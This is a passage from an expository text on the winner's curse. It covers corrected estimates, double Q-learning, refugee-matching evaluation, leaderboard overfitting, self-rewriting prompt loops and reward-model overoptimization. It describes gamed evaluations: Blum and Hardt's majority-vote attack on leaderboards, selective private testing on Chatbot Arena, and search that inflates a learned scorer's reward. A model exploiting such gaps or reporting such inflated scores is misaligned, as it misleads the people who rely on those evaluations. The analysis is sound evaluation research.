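Hybrid inference limits how extreme the conditional results can be. It first sets aside a small part of the error allowance, such as 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, for an interval that covers all the candidates at once. It then applies the conditional calculation, assuming the true value lies in this interval. The interval extends 3.0 standard errors to either side of the winner's estimate for two candidates and 4.6 for a thousand, so search breadth again affects the result, but only through this limit. The table shows both corrections for two candidates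 when the winner's estimate is 3.

| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional estimate | Hybrid estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 | 0.1 |

For an option that scored 3 and won narrowly, a conditional estimate of −3.8 is hard to act on, and even the hybrid estimate of 0.1 is a severe reduction. The hybrid method is more stable, but the tradeoff is that its intervals are guaranteed only on average over the possible winners, not for each winner separately.

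Andrews and colleagues applied both methods to the job-training experiment, called JOBSTART. At one site, in San Jose, participants earned over \$6,500 more than the control group across two years. The US government then tried to copy the program at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of \$1,135. In simulations based on JOBSTART, the uncorrected estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, so selection looks like a natural explanation. But on the actual data both corrections barely changed the San Jose estimate, because no other site came close to it. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure to replicate. San Jose had also done well in a separate trial, which supports this. (They had to reconstruct the standard errors, since the originals were lost.)

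The correction mattered more in selecting neighborhoods where poor children go on to earn more as adults. Across 50 American urban areas, children in the selected neighborhoods would rank 12.3 percentiles higher in the income distribution according to the uncorrected estimates, 10.3 according to the hybrid estimate and 8.2 according to the conditional one. The intervals averaged 1.1 percentiles wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one.

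### Double Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

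Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Because the action-value estimates are noisy, their maximum tends to exceed the true value of the best action. The update copies part of this error into the estimate for the earlier state, where another maximum can select it.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, used roulette to demonstrate the problem. The agent could make 170 different one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of \$0. After 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at more than \$22. If a bet on a single number wins on the first trial, it looks worth \$35, and the maximum passes this value on to the other bets. The error persists because the learning rate on trial $n$ was $1/n$ and the discount factor was 0.95, so an error shared by all the bets shrinks by only a fraction $0.05/n$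 on that trial. After 100,000 trials, more than half of an error from the first trial remains. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the estimates to a little under \$10.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update $Q^A$, it finds the action $a^*$ that $Q^A$ ranks highest in the new state but uses the value $Q^B(s',a^*)$. Because the two sets learn from separate experiences, the luck that inflates an action's value in $Q^A$ does not carry over to $Q^B$. The agent can still use both sets to choose actions. In roulette, the estimates approached the correct values much faster than those of ordinary Q-learning.

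The double estimator can be too low, because Q-learning needs the value of the best action and $a^*$ may be a different one. For two independent sets of unbiased estimates,

$$E[\mu^B_{a^*}]=E[\mu_{a^*}]\le\max_a\mu_a.$$

The shortfall equals the average regret of choosing actions by the first set. It is zero when all actions are equally good, which is when the single maximum overestimates most.

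In reinforcement learning, the second estimate can improve behavior, unlike a new study of a choice already made, because the agent uses the values of later states to choose earlier actions. In a small maze with random rewards, double Q-learning earned much more per step than Q-learning, although its value estimates were not much more accurate. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in the field.

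### The best correction depends on the goal

Berman and colleagues compared these corrections on seven targets. Three concern the winner's value: the forecast's average error, its mean squared error, and how often a 95% interval contains the true value. Three more are the same measures for the value of the best available treatment, and the seventh is regret. They simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, 20,000 times for each setting. The table gives their recommendations, with the gap between treatments in standard deviations of the outcome.

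| True gap | Least biased forecast for the winner | Most reliable interval | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cross-fitting | sample splitting | no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | cross-fitting | hybrid or empirical likelihood | no correction |
| 0.8 | no correction | no correction | no correction |

Their own method, empirical likelihood, keeps every value for the best treatment that a test on the data doesn't reject. It uses a different rejection cutoff when the treatments are tied in a preliminary test.

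Correcting a forecast for bias usually makes it more variable. A company that replaces its web page only if the improvement is statistically significant may therefore reject a good new page because of the correction. When the gap was large, the uncorrected forecast also had the lowest mean squared error.

Choosing by the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret because it used all the data. Bootstrap corrections gave the same regret because they don't change the choice, while splitting the data made mistakes more likely by leaving less of it for the choice. But both treatments had the same number of participants and equally noisy outcomes, so these simulations can't show whether pessimism or shrinkage would improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others.

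A further simulation imitated experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, with two to ten versions of a page, 5,700 visitors and no true effect for 82% of versions. Cross-fitting was the least biased method when there were few versions, but Bayesian shrinkage and the bootstrap were about as unbiased when there were more. Choosing a version without any correction had the lowest regret throughout.

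### When a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

Fresh data remove the bias only if the new estimate is unbiased. That condition often fails when a policy gives different people different treatments. If a policy would send a refugee to Denver but the agency sent that person to Dallas, nobody knows whether the refugee would have found work in Denver. Analysts often use a model's prediction instead.

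Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model, optimize a decision with it and report the improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. All but two evaluated the decision with a model's predictions, and 35 used the very model that had chosen it. Many papers gave no justification. The others relied on some of these four:

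- The model is accurate on held-out data, stable across samples and well calibrated.
- The historical data come from random assignment.
- The model is flexible enough to include the true relationship.
- One sample trains the model that chooses the policy, and a separate sample trains the model that evaluates it.

Fitting a second model to new data seems to provide the fresh check that the problem calls for, but a second model of the same kind can share the first one's systematic errors. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment whose benefit rises in proportion to the dose, up to a dose of, say, 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. The line predicts that a dose of 1 is best and gives 99.5% of the maximum benefit, but a patient who takes that dose gets none.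 Fitting a line to a new sample gives the same result, so the second model agrees with the wrong prediction.

A more flexible model can fail too, because analysts regularize such models, meaning that they shrink estimated effects that the data don't clearly determine. Suppose refugees with more education are more likely to find work in both city A and city B, but nearly everyone in the data went to B. The data can't show whether education helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then recommends sending less educated refugees to A, where it predicts their lack of education will matter less, and predicts a gain that doesn't exist. A second sample would lead to the same split.

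Bastani and colleagues measured the problem under realistic conditions by simulating a refugee program with 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of employment depended on the person and the place, but not on how well the two matched. Since every location had a fixed number of spaces, no assignment could raise expected employment. The team trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. With boosted decision trees, the method in the original 2018 proposal for refugee matching, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Published estimates for real programs range from 22% to 75%.

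Two other kinds of model produced smaller false gains. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data removed most of the bias for one kind of model, only part of it for boosted trees, and none for LASSO, a regularized linear method. The ranking of the models changed in other versions of the simulation, so the ranking doesn't show which model to trust.

### Inverse propensity weighting and the real refugees

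Inverse propensity weighting, the same reweighting that analysts apply to website logs, doesn't rely on the model's predictions. Here it uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the probability of each assignment and didn't use the outcomes to choose the policy.

The drawback is that this check is noisy. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match, and if a third of refugees find work, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, where 30,000 records are enough to train a convincing model but too few to check its predictions this way.

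An augmented version reduces the noise by starting from the model's predictions and correcting them. Let $m_i$ be the model's prediction for person $i$ under the new policy, $Y_i$ the observed outcome, and $p_i$ the probability of the assignment that the policy recommends. The estimate is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[m_i+\frac{\mathbf 1\{i\text{ matches}\}}{p_i}\,(Y_i-m_i)\right].$$

The second term estimates the model's average error under the new policy, so the result is unbiased even if the model is wrong, and a good model only makes the result more precise.

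Bastani and colleagues had sent their criticism to the researchers behind the 2018 proposal, who responded by applying these methods to real records from an American resettlement agency. About 34% of the refugees had found work under the agency's own assignments. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reports the following gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

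| Method | Original 2018 data and model | Newer data and model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions alone | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Augmented, with observed match rates | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

Bansak and colleagues tried ten combinations of data and methods, and every estimated gain was positive. They find no evidence that the winner's curse produced the original results. They argue that regularization can have the opposite effect. A model may detect which refugees suit which places but understate the differences, so the true gain is larger than predicted.

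These results make a real benefit likely, but its size remains very uncertain. On the original data, the augmented estimate is 3.6 points below the model's prediction, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the prediction could be entirely spurious or considerably too low. The ten combinations also reuse many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies would be. The two papers are compatible because a method that can produce large estimated gains where none exist may still be roughly right where gains are real.

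### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

An unbiased test is of little use if the chosen policy's estimate is too noisy to confirm anything. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore account for the later test when choosing the policy. They look for the policies that best trade off the expected improvement against the expected z-score, where the z-score is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error.

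In the simplest case, person $n$ either gets a treatment or doesn't, the treatment changes the outcome by $\tau_n$, and $\eta_n$ is the variance of the weighted estimate of that change. The policy with the highest z-score starts from the existing treatment probabilities and moves each one in proportion to $\tau_n/\eta_n$, until the first of them reaches 0 or 1. People whose outcomes are noisy stay close to their old probability, which keeps most of their noise out of the comparison. The highest possible expected z-score is

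$$\sqrt{\sum_n\frac{\tau_n^2}{\eta_n}}.$$

Suppose each of 200 people in an experiment had a 50% chance of being treated, and treatment raises everyone's expected outcome from −0.1 to 0.1. The standard deviation of outcomes is 0.5 for half of the people and 2 for the other half. Treating everyone gives the largest expected improvement, 0.1 per person, but an expected z-score of only 0.97. The policy with the highest expected z-score treats everyone in the less variable group and 53% of the other group. Its expected improvement is only 0.053, but its expected z-score of 2.06 raises the chance of a statistically significant result (a z-score above 1.96) from about 16% to 54%.

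The decision-maker can choose any policy between the one that maximizes expected improvement and the one that maximizes the z-score, trading expected improvement for confidence. Nearly all of these intermediate policies assign treatments partly at random, whereas ordinary optimization gives each person a definite treatment. Adding people with very noisy outcomes can lower the z-score of the policy that maximizes expected improvement, but it never lowers the highest z-score that any policy can achieve.

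In several simulations, the method found policies with confirmed improvements where ordinary optimization failed. The formulas assume known treatment effects and variances, but in practice a model has to estimate them from training data. If the model is wrong, the method may choose a poor policy, but the test remains valid because the held-out outcomes played no part in the choice. Like a variance penalty, the method favors policies close to the existing one, so it may pass over a much better policy that the available data can't confirm.

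## What changes when the search learns from its own scores?

An adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, can inflate the winner's score much faster than a search that doesn't. Examples include an engineer who tests a model, looks at the score and adjusts the model, and a program that keeps rewriting its best candidate so far.

Suppose an analyst scores $k$ candidates on the same $n$ test cases. If the analyst chooses all the candidates in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that the largest error is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the largest error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

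When the choice of each candidate depends on earlier scores, the union bound has to cover every candidate that the analyst might have tried, including those that other scores would have led to. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) counts these candidates for an analyst who uses a fixed rule to choose each one from the earlier scores. A score on $n$ right-or-wrong cases has $n+1$ possible values, so there is one possible first candidate, $n+1$ possible second candidates, and $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible candidates in round $k$. The logarithm in the penalty is therefore about $k\ln n$ instead of $\ln k$. With 10,000 cases, 100 candidates and a 5% failure probability, the penalty rises from 0.019 to 0.21.

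A penalty that covers every policy in a class also covers whichever one an adaptive search picks from it, so the search never needs a larger penalty than that. A larger penalty matters when nobody can say in advance which policies the search might produce.

### An attack by majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that reaches the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate. It targets competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For yes-or-no labels, the attack works as follows:

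1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each test case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 test labels, an average kept list is right on 50.6% of them. This advantage comes from luck, but the lists are independent, so a majority vote among hundreds of them has a larger advantage on the same labels. The vote is still a random guess on new cases. Only the final submission uses earlier scores.

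| Random lists | Public score of the best list | Public score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% | 50% |

These are calculated averages. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The public score improved quickly as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Moderate rounding doesn't prevent the attack. In theory, it still works if every score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points here.

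### Releasing less information

The attack needs a score for every submission, so a leaderboard can limit it by revealing less about the scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$, only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a team can improve by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. To describe everything the team has learned, it is enough to list when those improvements happened and what the new scores were. This limits the number of candidates that the union bound has to cover. After $k$ submissions, the probability that the reported best score is off by more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ is at most

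$$\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2n+\left(\tfrac1\eta+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta}+1\right).$$

A small margin reveals more and requires a larger $\varepsilon$, while a large margin makes the report coarse. The best compromise gives an error of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can achieve an error below order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even when teams fix their submissions in advance.

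The guarantee is loose for short competitions. With 4,000 labels and a 5% failure probability, it allows an error of 0.22 after 1,000 submissions, twice the error that the majority vote produces on an ordinary leaderboard. After 10,000 submissions it allows 0.24, compared with 0.31 for the vote. In simulations, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin had a far smaller error than the guarantee allows. Under attack, its error was no larger than the best random list would produce by chance.

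The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far. Scoring every submission accurately is much harder, and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can do so for many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen submissions. Teams can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with $M$ accounts, keeping the error within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $M/\epsilon^3$ test cases, so for a test set of fixed size, eight times as many accounts double the error.

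*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes two defenses for analysts who have their own training data. One of them, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it only confirms that they agree; if they are far apart, it returns a number with random noise added. The method relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the answers. It can answer a number of queries exponential in $n$, as long as the analyst overfits at most about $n^2$ times.

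Their second method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's held-out accuracy is above 80%. If nearly all the answers are the expected ones, a short list of exceptions describes the whole exchange. If $b$ bits can describe it, at most $2^b$ exchanges were possible, so adaptivity multiplies the failure probability by at most $2^b$. The penalty therefore grows with $b$ as it does in an Occam bound.

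### Why older benchmarks held up

Researchers reused the same image-recognition test sets for years with far less overfitting than the worst case allows. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the photograph collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. Mania and colleagues, who include Recht, report that accuracy dropped on the new sets but that reuse had caused little or no overfitting. The newest models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, yet they also did better on the new ones. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting.

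Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to similarity between models. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the group's average accuracy of 75.6%, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which lowers the inflation by about a third. The ordinary union bound allows researchers to test about 257,000 fixed models before an error above one percentage point becomes likely. Accounting for similarity raises that number fourfold.

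ImageNet's size also helps. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 0.19 percentage points, so even the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would appear only 0.6 points more accurate than it is. Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that many researchers use the test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, so they behave as if they were using the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed.

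None of these explanations protects a small test set against an automated search, which is how many developers now tune language models.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects new votes continuously, but developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that Meta privately tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The total was 43 including the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10 from January to March, and no academic laboratory tested any. Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

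To measure the advantage, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within their margins of error of about 20 points each, but a developer who can choose between scores benefits from this kind of luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score just over 20 points too high. The study's simulations are less useful, because one passage says that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points and another says that testing 20 adds about 50. The simulated versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real.

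Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. From its own analysis, Arena estimates that the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

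New votes solve the forecasting problem, though slowly if the old votes still count. If a model wins a private comparison on 3,000 votes and later has 30,000 in total, about a tenth of the original inflation in its score remains. The blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the weaker scores, from which the public could learn something about how well the developer builds models.

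Developers can also train on the questions and votes they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. If the effect carries over to the real leaderboard, new votes won't remove it, because new voters ask similar questions and have similar tastes.

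### Automated searches for better prompts

Developers often let a program search for the prompt, or instructions, that makes a language model score best. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such searches with 11 models on math and law questions. Their method, SIREN, repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two to evaluate the shortlist of prompts from a search. It uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure their weighted average score. The winning prompt's score on all the questions was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher than the study's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method.

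Much of this difference arises because the reference value is close to the average of the whole shortlist, which the best prompt should beat even without inflation. The weights are proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a prompt's accuracy between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%. Another method in the same study gives a fairer comparison. It picks a single winner on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The winner's score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than its score on the other half, so its inflation was probably below one point. These questions weren't used to create the prompts, so the result measures only the inflation from the final choice from the shortlist.

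In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), one model repeatedly edited the prompt used by small language models. The program used greedy acceptance, keeping any edit that raised the score on the same 40 questions each time. In runs where no large improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on 120 separate questions. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

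PACE replaces greedy acceptance with a betting test. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on each question that only one of the two prompts answers correctly. The stake grows by half if the new prompt is correct and shrinks by half otherwise. PACE accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which requires at least eight more wins than losses. If the edit is no better, the stake can't grow on average, so it reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee applies to each decision, not to a whole run. In runs with one large improvement to find, PACE accepted that improvement and nothing else. When the available improvement was smaller, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

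### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran the most thorough test of such loops. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen2.5 model received its current instructions and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The program scored these on the same $n$ selection questions every round and kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on another 600 questions that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school math (GSM8K).

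Their noise model describes the measured gain of version $i$ over the current instructions as

$$\hat\Delta_i=\Delta_i+c+\eta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error that all four versions share because the program compares them with the same current instructions, and $\eta_i$ is the version's own error. On fresh questions the shared error averages zero, and the best version's gain is too high on average by the amount that Bayesian shrinkage would remove:

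$$a_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{t^2+e^2}}.$$

Here $t$ is the standard deviation of the true gains, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the versions' own errors. $a_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal variables, which is 1.03 for four versions. If $t$ is 7 points and $e$ is 5.6 points, which are plausible values for 16 questions, the overstatement is 3.6 points. With 256 questions, $e$ falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement falls to 0.3 points.

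Accepting only apparent improvements adds to this, because most new versions are worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. If a new version is truly one standard error worse than the current one, the program accepts it only when its score is too high by more than one standard error. Such accepted versions are overestimated by 1.53 standard errors on average.

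For versions accepted in the first round, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions and 3.8 with 64. The observed values were 9.1 and 3.2. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main experiment, which had eight runs per setting. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

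| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

(1.5B and 7B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.) The larger selection set made the scores far less inflated in every setting, but it clearly improved the instructions only on TREC. On Banking77, the scores from loops with 16 questions showed a gain of 12.5 points when the actual gain was zero. The runs did not reproduce the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn found.

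A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

### Why stricter acceptance rules didn't help

Hu and Tang tested three rules stricter than greedy acceptance, using 16 selection questions. On TREC, a 5% significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one, because it rejected real improvements. A Bayesian rule, with a prior from separate pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average across all settings. Choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below. The last two differences could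 be due to chance, but neither rule showed any overall benefit.

The Bayesian rule did work in isolated decisions on fresh questions. There, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better in the settings that had a pilot.

One possible explanation is that reused questions already make greedy acceptance stricter. If the current instructions won partly by luck, a new version has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in", and the data fit it but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the scores of versions accepted against an earlier winner were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that the model implies for fresh questions. The inflation in the current instructions' score also grew more slowly over time, from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that.

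In a small experiment with three runs per method, drawing new questions in every round removed the inflated bar for accepting a new version. The loop then accepted twice as many versions, but its final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused the questions. New questions make each comparison unbiased, but they also give every harmful version a new chance to be accepted because of a lucky score.

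### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two widely available prompt optimizers. GEPA repeatedly examines a program's mistakes and rewrites its instructions, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions at the start (16 here) and then searches among them. The table shows averages over five runs, in percentage points. "Predicted" is the overstatement that the noise model implies.

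| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Real gain | Overstatement | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
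| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's overstatement was 1.5 to 1.9 times the prediction, while MIPROv2's was below it. The prediction accounts for the number of candidates but not how the search produced them. GEPA builds new candidates from earlier ones that scored well on the same questions, so luck can accumulate, which can't happen with MIPROv2's fixed candidates. The comparison is only suggestive, because several of MIPROv2's candidates often tied for first place, and the prediction doesn't allow for ties.

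A larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but did nothing measurable for GEPA. Under a fixed budget of evaluations, GEPA produced 91 candidates with 16 questions and only 9 with 256, so better measurement came at the expense of search. When GEPA started from a program that was already good, it reported gains of 25.0 points on both tasks with 16 questions. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. (These are the scores GEPA uses internally. Its developers published results from separate test sets.)

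### What 64 fresh questions can do

A loop's progress can be measured without bias using relatively few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instructions and the nearly final ones on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions normally uses. In 151 such runs, the gains the loops reported were too high by 10.8 points on average. Using the fresh questions removed this bias and reduced the typical error of a single report from 15.5 points to 5.7.

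Shrinking each accepted gain using only the loop's own data also removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinkage corrects the differences between versions within one round but does not correct the luck that builds up in the current instructions over many rounds.

An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Doubling the number of fresh questions to 128 lowers the error to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

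## What happens when an AI system searches harder against a learned scorer?

A learned scorer, such as a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, lets a developer search thousands of a language model's outputs without anyone reading them. As the search widens, the score of the chosen output keeps rising, but its real quality may level off or fall. How soon quality stops rising depends mostly on the scorer's errors on outputs that the language model rarely produces.

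### Best-of-N and the logarithm of breadth

The simplest such search is best-of-$N$. The developer draws $N$ outputs from a base model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes high-scoring outputs more common than they are in the base model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the distribution of outputs has changed.

To calculate it, let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

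$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N+(N-1)\,E[\ln u]=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

since $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of $N$. The divergence is 3.6 for 100 samples and 8.2 for 10,000, or about $\ln N-1$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers long used as if it were exact, is an upper limit. The true divergence can be lower because a model may produce the same output several times. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many samples the developer draws. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that repeats are rare.

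Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so it has no $N$. But the trained model's KL divergence from the base model can take the place of $\ln N$ in a bound on inflation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a short argument to limit the true reward that a search can gain, and the same argument limits scorer error. Let $Q$ be the base model's distribution of outputs, $P$ the distribution after the search, and $K$ the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$. For any function $f$ of the output,

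$$E_P[f]\le K+\ln E_Q[e^f].$$

Suppose the scorer's error $\varepsilon$ averages zero over the base model's outputs and is sub-Gaussian with width $\sigma$. Setting $f=t\varepsilon$ gives the same expression to minimize as for the largest of $N$ errors, with $K$ in place of $\ln N$, so

$$E_P[\varepsilon]\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

For best-of-N, this bound is slightly tighter than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With 100 samples and $\sigma = 1$, it gives 2.69, while the older bound gives 3.03. The exact average of the largest error is 2.51 when the errors are independent and normal.

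### The 2022 overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how output quality changes when the search goes too far. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" score in their place. It labeled pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N or reinforcement learning to search for outputs that a small scorer rated highly.

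The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

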